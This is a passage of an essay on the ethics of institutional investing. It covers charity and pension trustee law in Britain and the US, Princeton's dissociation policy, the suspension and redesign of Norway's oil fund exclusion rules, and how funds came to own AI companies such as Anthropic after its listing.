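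A constraint such as "not through me" applies to anything that can act for reasons, and a fund seems to qualify because it buys and sells shares, casts votes and makes promises. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued against treating such descriptions as shorthand for what a group's members do (here, the trustees), partly because a group can be committed to a conclusion that most of its members reject.

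Suppose three trustees agree to exclude a company if it is wronging people and owning its shares would make the fund complicit. Ann thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks the company is wronging people, but that owning its shares wouldn't make the fund complicit. Carla thinks owning the shares would make the fund complicit, but that the company is wronging nobody. A majority therefore believes each condition is met, yet if the trustees vote directly on exclusion, they will reject it by two to one. Each trustee's views are consistent, but the board has to choose between the majority's vote against exclusion and the majority's views on the two conditions, which together imply exclusion.

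A board could show integrity by standing by the reasons it has adopted even when that becomes expensive. This integrity is much thinner than George the chemist's, because a fund can't feel cut off from its convictions, and its board can often change them by passing a resolution. When an institution's keeping its commitments matters, it is usually because people have relied on them. Someone who left her savings to a temperance charity could fairly complain if the trustees put the money into a brewery.

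An institution's integrity therefore depends on what it has committed to do. A church commits to living by a view of right and wrong, so some investments could betray that view. A pension fund commits to paying pensions, so if integrity requires anything of its trustees, it requires them not to give up returns the fund needs to keep that commitment.

A trustee also has reason to keep her own hands clean, because she votes on what the fund buys, but she can do so by resigning. If she instead persuades the board to adopt an exclusion that costs the fund's 50,000 members $5 million, each member pays an average of $100. People often defend a costly refusal on the grounds that the person who refuses bears the cost, but she can't use that defense when the cost falls on the members.

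### Charities and what they are for

English charity law starts from the institution's purpose. In what was the leading case for thirty years, the Bishop of Oxford and two other priests sued the Church Commissioners over investments in South Africa. The Commissioners, who provide financial help for Church of England clergy, already refused to invest in arms, gambling, tobacco and newspapers, but the bishop wanted a stricter policy. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, declined to grant the declarations the bishop requested.

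Nicholls's general remarks had more influence than his decision, and the High Court's *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022) reviews them at length. Nicholls thought trustees should normally seek the best return, since a charity can do more with more money. But he thought a cancer charity should not hold tobacco shares, because the tobacco business conflicts with the charity's aims. Trustees may also avoid an investment that would deter donors or the people the charity helps. They must not use the charity's investments to make moral statements at its expense, though they may accommodate other people's moral objections if this doesn't risk significant financial harm.

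The cancer charity has a reason to sell its tobacco shares because owning them conflicts with its purpose of curing cancer. This reason does not depend on any effect, since someone else will buy the shares and people will smoke as much as before. It is also more than a wish to avoid taint, because an arms company could be just as bad without conflicting with that purpose.

The charities in the 2022 case, the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, had about £42 million and £22 million. Both work on environmental protection and on helping people in need. They had already sold their shares in fossil fuel companies, except for single shares they kept to put pressure on directors at shareholder meetings. Their trustees wanted to exclude, as far as practicable, any investment inconsistent with the Paris climate agreement. The Charity Commission's barrister said the policy would rule out more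 than half of publicly traded companies. The trusts' investment manager estimated that it would rule out about a fifth of what they could otherwise invest in. The trustees admitted they could not say how much this would cost them, but they were aiming for a return of 4 per cent a year above inflation.

Mr Justice Green approved the policy. He held that a conflict between an investment and a charity's purposes gives trustees a discretion to sell, not a duty. They should weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against the likelihood and seriousness of any financial loss. He warned trustees to be careful about deciding on "purely moral grounds", because a charity's supporters may reasonably disagree about morals. The Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* accepted his summary of the law in full, and added that trustees are free to invest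 for the best return alone.

Green thought it reasonable for the trustees to believe that emissions would fall appreciably only if investment policies shifted dramatically. But £64 million could not produce such a shift, and his test does not require trustees to show that their own sale will help. Trustees of an English charity can therefore act on a reason that doesn't depend on having an effect, as long as they can connect it to the charity's purposes and have thought about the cost.

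It is less clear what makes a reason purely moral. Fry (2023), in *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, points out that both trusts had general charitable purposes. The excluded companies arguably conflicted with the work the trustees had chosen to do rather than with the purposes themselves. The trustees may also have acted partly from a moral duty to limit climate change. This is a serious problem for the test, because trustees with broad purposes can present almost any moral objection as a conflict with those purposes. For example, a charity for people in need could say that a hazardous venture conflicts with its purposes because it may put many more people in need.

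The distinction still seems worth keeping. Donors gave money for a purpose, and a trustee who has to connect an exclusion to that purpose can't simply impose her own conscience on them. The distinction works best where the purpose is narrow, as it is for the cancer charity.

### Members who want different things

Members of a pension fund have usually agreed on nothing beyond wanting a pension, and many had to join when they took a job. The philosopher Peter Dietsch argues in *Exit versus voice* that such members are owed some control over how the fund invests.

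Dietsch's argument depends on a disagreement about what responsible investment is for. Members with a consequentialist profile want to change what companies do, and will support whichever works better, divestment or engagement. Members with a clean-hands profile don't want to own certain companies, whatever that achieves. Dietsch also describes a communitarian profile. A professor with this profile might care less about her own share of the fund than about whether the whole fund reflects her university's values.

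Trustees can justify their choice of method to members who share their goal. If the members want cleaner companies, the trustees can show them evidence that voting works better than selling. But this evidence can't show that the members ought to have that goal. In *My pension fund, my conscience*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, Dietsch gives the example of telling a clean-hands investor that the fund will do its best to improve an arms producer's business practices. This won't satisfy her, because she didn't want to own an arms producer at all. Dietsch concludes that it is unjust to impose one profile on everybody, and he applies this to campaigners for divestment as well as to their opponents.

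Dietsch objects that members have no say. One reply is that trustees have to invest the money somehow, so they can't avoid imposing some goal on members. Even a fund that buys the whole market has chosen to pursue a good return and ignore everything else. Dietsch can accept this, because his objection also applies to a fund that buys the whole market without asking its members.

Trustees who do ask the members will often hear from only some of them. Suppose a university's pension plan has 1,000 members, and 350 of them reply to a survey about excluding arms companies. That is a respectable response rate, but the replies may not represent the whole membership, since people who object to a holding are probably more likely to reply. If 80 per cent of those who replied favoured the exclusion, they would make up only 28 per cent of the members. The 650 who did not reply might agree, disagree or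 not care.

### Votes and menus

Dietsch considers four institutional arrangements for giving members control, ranging from democratic decisions to a choice of alternative portfolios. Voting gives every member a voice, but he acknowledges that it doesn't ensure the fund respects everyone's convictions. A member who wants clean hands but is outvoted on whether to sell shares in an arms company still has a stake in that company through the fund.

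A menu of investment packages lets each member choose for herself. Dietsch suggests that funds could be required to offer at least three. One would exclude arms, tobacco and fossil fuels. A less strict one would exclude arms, tobacco and the ten companies with the worst environmental records. A third, for members who prefer engagement, would exclude nothing and rely on shareholder activism.

No menu of portfolios will fit everybody's convictions, and running extra portfolios costs money. Suppose each one has fixed costs of $50,000 a year. In a plan with 1,000 members, that is $50 each if everyone shares the cost, but $2,500 each if only the 20 people who chose the portfolio pay for it. Dietsch proposes pooling members across a province or country, which would allow more portfolios. This would probably work for arms and tobacco, but it would not help much with a conviction that only a few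 dozen people hold.

Menus work well for clean-hands members, who can move their own money out of the companies they object to. But they reduce the influence of members who want the fund to use its votes. If a fund owns 3 per cent of a company and members with a third of the money move to a portfolio that excludes it, the fund keeps 2 per cent of the votes. A menu also does not satisfy the professor who wanted the whole fund to take a stand.

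Many members will never choose a portfolio, so the default matters more than the other options. Dietsch notes that Australia requires pension plans to give members some choice, but that the default there is still a widely diversified portfolio. A plan could let members vote on the default and give a separate portfolio to those who lose the vote. This seems better than a vote or a menu of portfolios alone, though members who don't pay attention would still end up in whatever the voters prefer.

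### Conscience against the return

If a fund can have only one portfolio, a member who wants clean hands may conflict with one who wants the highest return. Dietsch compares the member who wants clean hands to a pacifist whom the state excuses from military service. States excuse pacifists because their convictions are deep, and do not do the same for people who would simply prefer not to serve. On this view, a wish for more money looks like an ordinary preference and should give way to the other member's conviction.

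The comparison helps her less than it seems to. The army asks a pacifist to kill people, whereas the fund asks its member to own perhaps $10 of an arms company through an intermediary. States also usually excuse only the pacifist rather than abolish the army, and they often require him to do other work instead. By analogy, the member can ask for a way out at her own expense, but not for the fund to sell everyone's shares.

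The other member may also have a stronger reason than preference for wanting the money. If an exclusion lowers returns from 5 per cent a year to 4.9, a cleaner with $100,000 in the fund would have about $5,000 less after 20 years. She earned that money, and she may need it for heating or medicine. It is hard to see why her colleague's discomfort about an arms company should come first.

Compulsory membership gives the clean-hands member both a grievance and an excuse, because she can't leave the fund without leaving her job. Langtry is unusually hard on small shareholders in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, but he allows people to join a scheme that their job requires. If he is right, she is not doing wrong by being a member. She can still reply that having an excuse doesn't settle her complaint against the trustees. Similarly, someone whose employer made her eat meat would be blameless but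 would still have good reason to ask for a meal without it.

Her claim is therefore strong when respecting it costs other members little, and it weakens as that cost rises. If two funds have the same fees, risk and expected return, but only one excludes arms, the trustees should choose that one. The members who want a return lose nothing, and at least one member gains something she cares about deeply. Nobody has to decide whether she is right about arms. The case would be less clear if other members objected just as deeply to the exclusion.

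### What British pension trustees may consider

British law gives a member's conscience roughly this much weight, and a trustee's own conscience less. In *Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984), the miners' union had appointed half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme, including its leader, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees blocked a plan to invest more overseas and in energy companies that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry held that trustees of a scheme for providing financial benefits should seek the best return, and must not refuse a beneficial investment because of their own views.

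Megarry left room for members' views if they all shared them. He imagined a trust whose beneficiaries are all adults who strictly condemn such things as alcohol, tobacco and armaments. He thought it might not benefit them to know that they were getting more money because the trust invested in these. This is almost exactly the idea of moral taint, since the beneficiaries would rather have less money than profit from these investments, even though selling the shares would not make anybody drink less. Megarry expected such cases to be very rare.

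He also said that trustees who decide on wholly wrong grounds would not be liable if there turned out to be good reasons for their decision. A board that sells its shares in a coal company out of disgust may therefore be safe if the company was a poor investment anyway. That gives trustees an incentive to find a financial reason. Dietsch observes that the University of California explained its exit from fossil fuels by the risk of losing money on them. Such an explanation carries little legal risk, but it removes most of what a sale could express, because selling a share for fear that its price will fall does not condemn the company.

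Megarry's decision has many critics, and *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* reports that some of them say it has no basis in earlier law. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, took a more permissive view in its 2014 report, *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries*. It concluded that pension trustees may act on non-financial factors on two conditions. They must have "good reason to think" that the members agree with them, and the decision must not carry a "risk of significant financial detriment" to the fund.

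An expressive reason can pass this test, and trustees don't have to predict that the industry will notice their disapproval. The Law Commission's definition of non-financial factors includes "showing disapproval of certain industries", according to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' briefings.

The difficulty is finding out what members think. IFoA and ICSWG, which represent British actuaries and investment consultants, have told the Law Commission that the test seems unworkable for this reason. They cite the Association of Pension Lawyers, which believes members must essentially be unanimous. If that is right, the test permits very little, since a scheme with thousands of members will nearly always include someone who doesn't share the concern. But the words "good reason to think" seem to require less than unanimity. A well-run survey showing a large majority in favour and few strong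 objections ought to be enough, particularly for an exclusion that costs almost nothing.

The financial condition is also less precise than it looks. Two Supreme Court justices approved the test in 2020 but referred to a significant risk of financial detriment, which a barrister in the Butler-Sloss case argued might mean something different from the test's original wording. A 90 per cent chance of losing £1 per member is a significant risk of a trivial loss, while a 1 per cent chance of losing a third of the fund is a small risk of a very large one. Trustees who take the condition seriously would presumably worry much more about the second, whichever wording they follow.

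### The American tiebreaker

American law is stricter, and is becoming more so. ERISA, a federal statute, requires the people who run private-sector retirement plans to act solely in members' interests. It covers about 670,000 plans with roughly 90 million workers and retirees (Ballotpedia, 2026). Successive administrations have disagreed about whether this duty allows any consideration of environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors.

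A 2020 rule from Donald Trump's first term allowed plan managers to consider only "pecuniary" factors (Morgan Lewis, *US Administration Announces Intent to Replace Biden-Era ESG Rule*, 2025). The Labor Department under Joe Biden reversed it in 2022. Managers could then consider the economic effects of climate change and use ESG factors as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal investments (Weinberg, *News & Commentary*, 2026).

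Only the tiebreaker has much to do with clean hands. A manager who avoids coal because she expects it to lose money is making a financial judgement and would buy coal if her forecast changed. A tiebreaker would let her avoid a company because of what it does, without claiming that this would affect the company or the members' pensions.

A court in Texas upheld the 2022 rule. But on 28 May 2025, with an appeal pending, the Labor Department said it would stop defending the rule and write a new one, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Government Reopens Discussion of Private Pension Investments Expectations*. In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would require financial institutions and advisers to base their decisions only on economic factors. Ballotpedia reported in July that the Senate had not advanced it.

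The Labor Department's proposal, published in November 2026, would end both the tiebreaker and the provisions on participants' preferences, according to *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026). Officials expect ESG funds to become a rare choice in workplace plans. If the department adopts the proposal, a clean-hands reason will have no clear place in the rule, even when acting on it costs nothing and the members have asked for it.

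Two investments are hardly ever exactly equal, but a manager who wants to exclude a company can easily persuade herself that they are, and her clients would find it hard to prove her wrong. This is a reason to require her to show her calculations. If two investments really are equal, she still has to choose between them, and her members' consciences are a better guide than a coin toss.

ERISA does not cover university endowments. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law that requires institutions to consider their charitable purposes when they invest, so a university's trustees have more freedom than the managers of its staff's pension plan. The trustees may be able to refuse to own a company on principle when the plan's managers cannot.

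### Princeton's dissociation and the case for neutrality

Princeton University has used some of this freedom. Its guidelines set a presumption against taking positions on political, social or moral questions through the endowment. To overcome it, campaigners have to show considerable, thoughtful and sustained interest on campus, a central university value at stake, and a consensus about how the university should respond, but they don't have to show that the company will change.

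If the trustees agree, they can dissociate the university from the company, which means selling its holdings and, as far as possible, avoiding other financial relationships, including gifts, research grants and purchases. In 2022 the trustees dissociated from 90 companies in the thermal coal and tar sands businesses, and announced a fund to help replace the research money the university would lose. Ending these other relationships as well makes the university's disapproval much more credible.

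The best-known case against such gestures is the University of Chicago's Kalven Report of 1967. It argues that a university exists to discover and spread knowledge, and that criticism should come from its professors and students. A university that takes a side puts pressure on those who disagree, and it can't speak for all its members. This is a good argument against university statements. It also raises a form of Dietsch's problem, since professors disagree as much as pension members do and can't each choose a university policy from a menu.

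A university that holds the whole market comes closer to neutrality than one that publishes a list of 90 companies it won't deal with, because owning a diversified portfolio expresses so little. One could object that owning shares takes a side too. The report grants that a university has to act as an institution when it owns property, and that in exceptional cases its holdings may be incompatible with paramount social values.

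Princeton's requirement of consensus is a partial answer, because a statement that nearly everyone on campus supports puts pressure on few people. The requirement also limits what the rule can do, because by the time almost everyone agrees, they learn nothing new from the announcement, though they may still want the university to make it. When the danger is disputed, as it is with frontier AI, campaigners will probably never win the required consensus. Dissociating from an AI company would also require a university to give up the company's grants and stop paying for its models, which many of the university's researchers use every day.

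The objection from neutrality is weaker if the university doesn't announce the sale. Trustees who believe that a holding conflicts with the university's purposes could sell it and record their reasons only in the minutes. This would put no pressure on a professor who thinks the company is harmless, but it would probably disappoint the campaigners, most of whom want the university to make a public statement.

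## How Norway's fund met the problem with its technology shares

Norway saves its oil and gas revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. It is the world's largest sovereign fund, worth over 22 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion) in October 2026, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026), an analysis for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund, which owns shares in more than 7,000 companies.

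For two decades the fund had rules for excluding companies complicit in serious wrongs. In 2025 parliament suspended these rules when it looked as though they might apply to some of the world's largest technology companies. The dispute was about war and human rights, not catastrophic risks from AI. But large technology companies also build much of the world's frontier AI, so the case shows what can happen when an exclusion rule might apply to holdings this large.

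### A rule against taking part

In 2003 a committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver considered whether a shareholder could be complicit in a company's conduct. It concluded that the fund could be, because it buys shares to profit from the company, owning them creates a lasting connection, and the fund is free to invest elsewhere. These reasons hold whether or not selling the shares would help anyone.

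The profit motive is the most persuasive part of this argument, because a journalist who studies an arms dealer also has a lasting connection that she chose freely. A sceptic could still say that hoping to profit from a company at most taints the fund, without making it complicit. The committee used "complicity" for a link that involves no contribution to the wrong, much as Langtry and Sandbu do.

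The government adopted ethical guidelines in 2004 and set up an independent Council on Ethics to apply them. The grounds for exclusion covered products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, and conduct, such as serious human rights violations. In conduct cases, the Council asked whether there was an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to such violations in future. It then published a recommendation. The finance ministry made the final decision until 2015, when Norges Bank took over.

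The fund excluded companies to avoid taking part in what they did, although an exclusion might also influence a company. This explains some features of the system that would be odd in a campaign to change companies. The fund normally sold its shares before announcing an exclusion, which protected the price it received but gave up any pressure a public sale might have put on the company. It also didn't exclude companies to punish past conduct. For example, it excluded the retailer Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers and let it back in 2019.

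A second committee, under the law professor Ola Mestad, reviewed the guidelines in 2020 and kept this aim. The government then added a rule against companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic breaches of international law. According to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), Parliament unanimously affirmed that the fund had two equally important ethical objectives: to earn returns for current and future generations, and to avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. Nobody had yet had to say what would happen if the two conflicted on a large scale.

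### Caterpillar and the pause

In the summer of 2025 Norwegian journalists reported that the fund owned shares in companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza. In August, on the Council's advice, Norges Bank excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to destroy Palestinian property. The holding was about 0.1 per cent of the fund, but the United States protested strongly.

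The Council was also investigating technology companies. If a company can be complicit because an army misuses its bulldozers, it is hard to see why a company that sells computing power to the same army should be exempt. Tollersrud reports that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, who had previously led both Norway and NATO, thought the reasoning used against Caterpillar could force the fund to sell its shares in a large American technology company too. He said that excluding some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund.

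Stoltenberg told parliament on 23 October that the government would review the rules. On 4 November his Labour Party proposed pausing the Council's work, and parliament agreed the same day, without the usual committee stage or a public hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

Temporary rules followed on 7 November. The Council could still investigate companies and tell Norges Bank which ones it might want to talk to, but it could no longer recommend excluding companies for violating the ethical guidelines, and the bank could no longer exclude them on those grounds. The bank could still vote its shares, talk to companies and sell shares within its ordinary mandate.

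### What a tenth of the fund is worth

In mid-2025 the fund's six largest shareholdings were all in technology companies and made up about 10 per cent of its value. This doesn't mean that selling them would cost Norway a tenth of its savings, because the fund would get the money back and invest it in something else. If the companies it sells make up a fraction *w* of the fund, the effect on its return is

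$$w \times (r_T - r_O)$$

where *r*<sub>T</sub> is the return on those companies and *r*<sub>O</sub> is the return on whatever the fund buys instead.

If the six companies do 10 percentage points better than their replacements in a year, the fund's return is 1 percentage point lower, which is 220 billion kroner on a fund of 22,000 billion. If they do 10 points worse, the fund gains the same amount. The same gap for Caterpillar would change the fund's value by about 2.2 billion kroner.

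Good and bad years would partly cancel out over time. If the six companies earned half a percentage point a year more than their replacements on average, excluding them would cost the fund 11 billion kroner a year, or about 2,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The true figure could easily be higher, and it could also be negative. The fund would certainly lose the assurance of doing about as well as the market.

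Norway has reason to value that assurance. Ekspertrådet (2026), an expert council on the fund, notes that the fund's transfers help to finance more than a quarter of public spending. According to the Norwegian government, about 97 per cent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on its benchmark index, the list of investments that the ministry tells the bank to follow. Little comes from the bank's skill in departing from that list. A minister who gave up a tenth of the portfolio would be betting much more against the market than the bank normally does.

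But the index itself is becoming less diversified as a few companies come to dominate it. In September 2026 the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, wrote to the ministry about this and about geopolitical risk in *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). If the shares of six companies crashed together, a fund without them would lose less than the index. So Stoltenberg's argument is stronger as a point about staying close to the market than as a point about safety.

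### What the committee proposed

The government asked a nine-member committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to design new rules. The committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026:11), on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the business school where one committee member teaches, summarises the main proposals.

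The committee again gives the fund two ethical obligations. It should contribute to the welfare of present and future generations and seek to avoid companies where there is an unacceptable risk that they contribute to, or are responsible for, serious breaches of ethical standards. "Seek to avoid" is weaker than the ministry's earlier promise to "ensure" that the fund did not invest in such companies, although the wording matters less than what the bank would do under it.

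If the Council found an unacceptable risk, the bank would normally first try to influence the company as a shareholder, and would exclude it only if that failed. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the bank already had to consider whether engagement would work better before it excluded a company. The purpose of the rules changes more, because engagement is meant to improve the company, and the fund keeps profiting from it in the meantime. *Det finnes grenser i krig*, a campaign page by Norwegian People's Aid, objects that the bank could keep the shares for as long as it saw "reasonable prospects" of improvement. Dietsch's clean-hands investors would have no reason to accept this delay.

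The Council would continue to assess companies independently but would no longer recommend what to do about them, leaving that to the bank. The fund would still publish which companies it excluded and why, but according to Norsk Folkehjelp, the Council's assessments could remain secret even after the bank announced its decision.

The proposal that caused the most anger concerns nuclear weapons. The fund would still exclude companies that make them, except those based in allies of Norway that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, namely the United States, Britain and France. The fund could then buy shares in Lockheed Martin and in BAE Systems, the British company that is building frigates for Norway.

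Stoltenberg calls the present ban a paradox, because Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for protection but its fund can't invest in the companies that make them. The two positions are consistent, just as a town can need a prison without wanting to own shares in the company that runs it. But he has a point, because a country that thinks it is right to rely on these weapons can't easily maintain that making them is a serious wrong. If making them is not wrong, owning the shares would not make the fund complicit in anything.

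The exception is weak because it depends on alliances. The fund excluded nuclear weapons because their normal use violates basic humanitarian principles, and a warhead does the same damage to a city whoever made it. The nuclear proposal is also the closest the Norwegian debate came to the worry about AI. Fawzi Warsame, the leader of Labour's youth organisation, said, "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity."

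### Too big to exclude

The proposal most relevant to technology shares drew less attention than nuclear weapons did. Under the proposal, as Norsk Folkehjelp quotes it, the fund should not exclude a company if doing so could threaten the fund's ability to remain broadly diversified and global. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee reasoned that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and weaken its long-term return, so financial considerations should sometimes outweigh ethical ones.

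Schjerva's *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (2026) calls this "too big to exclude". A company like Microsoft or Nvidia could behave badly enough to qualify for exclusion and stay in the fund only because of its size. Exclusion, the fund's strongest ethical measure, would become harder to use as a company grew more powerful, although power is one reason for wanting to hold a company to account. The committee sets no size threshold, so the bank would have wide discretion.

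Schjerva is right that large companies would get better treatment, but may exaggerate what Norway would lose by not excluding them. If the finance research on divestment is correct, exclusion hardly hurts a company whose shares other investors want. It would mainly end Norway's part in the business and let Norway tell the world why. That public statement could have considerable influence. John Peder Egenæs, the head of Amnesty's Norwegian section, says in Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* that other investors and companies pay attention when the largest sovereign fund changes its criteria. He fears that the fund would never drop some companies, even after talks with them had failed.

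The committee would also let the bank consider how a company's home country might react. It points to the American response over Caterpillar and warns that, in an extreme case, exclusions could threaten the fund's access to markets. The Norwegian government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) raises a related danger, that foreigners might think the fund expresses Norwegian foreign policy. Schjerva replies that if threats affect the bank's decisions, Norway will have shown that threats work. A powerful government could then protect its companies without carrying out its threats, while companies from small countries would have no such protection.

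This is a good objection to giving way to minor threats, because doing so makes further threats more likely. It is less convincing in the extreme case. If the United States were really about to shut the fund out of its markets, Norway could reasonably decide that keeping its shares in one company was the lesser evil, just as people sometimes hand over their wallets to robbers.

According to Schjerva, the committee also proposes that selling generic products should not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if a customer uses them to commit serious wrongs. This could protect technology companies of any size, because cloud computing and AI models are useful for almost everything. The proposal has some merit, since a company that sells spades to a million customers isn't complicit in a murder that one of them commits with a spade. But the excuse is weaker when the seller knows what a particular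 customer is doing and continues to supply it, which was the complaint about Caterpillar. The proposal also wouldn't answer someone who objects to the risks a company takes in developing AI, since the company takes those risks itself.

Martin Sandbu, who argued as a philosopher that a tiny share can put its owner "in on the act", now writes for the Financial Times and has also criticised the proposals. According to Tollersrud, he thinks that weakening the Council invites Norwegian and foreign interests to press the authorities harder, and that Norway's reputation suffers if the country, richer than ever, can no longer afford ethical investing.

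The proposals are not yet in force. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said they would go out for consultation before the government formed its own view and made a proposal (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Labour governs without a majority and needs the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budget, and both parties attacked the nuclear exception. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, and only the Progress Party welcomed it.

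Stoltenberg has told the Norwegian trade union confederation, LO (2026), that a new framework from 2027 will be based on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for companies. That promise may be awkward for him, because in March 2026, according to LO, a UN working group said that removing the option of selling companies over breaches of international norms was incompatible with the UN principles. The group was criticising the pause, and the committee would bring exclusion back, but the same complaint might apply to any company that was too large to exclude. Under the temporary rules, the fund can't exclude any company until the new framework is in place.

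### Does size weaken the reason or raise its price?

Suppose two companies sell the same targeting software to an army that uses it to attack civilians. One makes up 0.01 per cent of the fund and the other 2 per cent. On the Graver committee's reasoning, the fund is complicit in both, since it hopes to profit from both, has a lasting connection to both and could have invested elsewhere. If anything, the larger holding is worse, because 200 times as much of the fund's money depends on that company's success. A company's size therefore doesn't seem to make the fund any less complicit in what the company does.

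Stoltenberg might reply that the fund never chose the larger company, because it buys the whole market. Small savers in an index fund have some justification for saying this, but it is harder for Norway, whose government chooses the index and has been removing companies from it for years. The fund has excluded over 70 companies under its coal rule alone, as Tveitdal notes, and people still describe it as an index fund. Once the Council has investigated a company and found an unacceptable risk, keeping its shares is also a decision about that company.

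A better reply appeals to the fund's purpose. Perhaps Norwegians could complain if politicians turned their index fund into something else, as donors can when trustees ignore a charity's purpose. But parliament's two objectives were to earn returns and avoid serious wrongs, not to track an index. Owning the whole market is a way to get good returns at low cost, so giving it up matters only as much as the returns and security Norway would lose.

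Losing the index therefore raises the price of refusing without weakening the reason to refuse. If the fund must never be complicit in serious wrongs, the price is irrelevant and Norway should sell. Norway has not treated complicity this way, since a country with two equally important objectives must expect to trade one against the other. A high enough price can then justify keeping the shares, but 2,000 kroner per person a year doesn't look high enough if a company is helping to kill civilians. Many Norwegians would probably agree. Norsk Folkehjelp cites a survey in which 73 per cent were willing for the fund to earn somewhat less if that helped to avoid human rights violations, although respondents didn't have to give up anything.

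Making exclusion depend on how much the fund would lose also has an odd consequence. Suppose the bank decides that the fund can lose companies worth up to 5 per cent of its value and still be broad enough. The Council then finds that four companies, each worth 2 per cent, are equally complicit in the same war. The bank excludes the first two, but excluding a third would take the total to 6 per cent, so the other two stay only because the Council reported on them later. The bank could avoid this by considering all four together, but it would still have to keep at least two companies that had behaved no better than the ones it sold.

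If excluding the companies would cost too much, the fund can still admit that something is wrong with keeping the shares, as Walzer thought politicians should when they dirty their hands for a good reason. It could publish the Council's findings, say what exclusion would cost, and perhaps give the dividends to the victims. The proposed secrecy would make this admission less likely. If the Council's assessment of a technology company stayed confidential, Norwegians couldn't tell whether the bank had kept the shares because it doubted that the company was doing wrong or because the company was too big to sell.

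## What the reasons require of a portfolio that holds AI companies

Norway's fund owns AI companies mainly because it owns a little of almost everything. Most large institutions are in a similar position, and AI companies became harder to avoid in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading.

### How institutions come to own AI companies

Before then, an institution that wanted a stake in a company focused almost entirely on building frontier AI usually had to invest privately. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, did this and became one of Anthropic's largest investors. It will keep its stake now that the company is public, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford also invested before the listing.

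Other institutions own AI companies through venture funds, whose managers choose the investments. In March 2025, Notable Capital put roughly 10 per cent of the American part of its fund into Anthropic, in a round that valued the company at $61.5 billion. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the investment baffled the fund's backers. *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein) says that some of the biggest public pension plans in the United States also stand to gain from Anthropic's listing.

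Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, set the previous record of $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build AI alongside other products and have been publicly traded for years. Amazon and Google also invested in Anthropic, so index funds indirectly owned a little of it before it listed.

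Index funds are now buying Anthropic's shares directly. MSCI, which compiles some of the most widely used indexes, scheduled Anthropic to join its main ones on 1 December, and FTSE Russell's global indexes should follow on 21 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 the same day (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). Funds that track the S&P 500 will have to wait at least a year, because that index admits only companies with 12 months of trading and a record of profits. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge.

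Anthropic's weight in these indexes will be small at first. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) explains that indexes count only the shares the public can buy, which Vanguard expected to be 5 to 7 per cent of the total. The weight will grow as founders, employees and early investors sell. Up to 303 million more shares could become available on 15 December, and up to another 303 million on 5 January.

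Faster entry to indexes slightly weakens the usual defence of index funds, that they only buy second-hand shares and so give companies no money. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules this year to admit large new companies sooner. One estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) is that index funds would buy the equivalent of 29 per cent of the shares Anthropic sold. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the funds to geese force-fed for foie gras. Investors will pay more for new shares if they know that index funds must buy some of them within weeks, whatever the price. Irvine's claim that demand for old shares helps companies to sell new ones is therefore more plausible for a newly listed company than for one that listed decades ago, although each saver's part in that demand is still tiny.

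Institutions also lend to large technology companies by buying their bonds. A bondholder has no vote, and the board doesn't act on her behalf. She wants the company to survive and repay her, but her return is fixed, so she gains nothing more if its risky projects succeed. For these reasons, it is harder to accuse her of complicity or taint than to accuse a shareholder. But if she buys a new bond that pays for a data centre, she does more for the company than someone who buys an existing share from another investor.

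### An endowment with $10 billion

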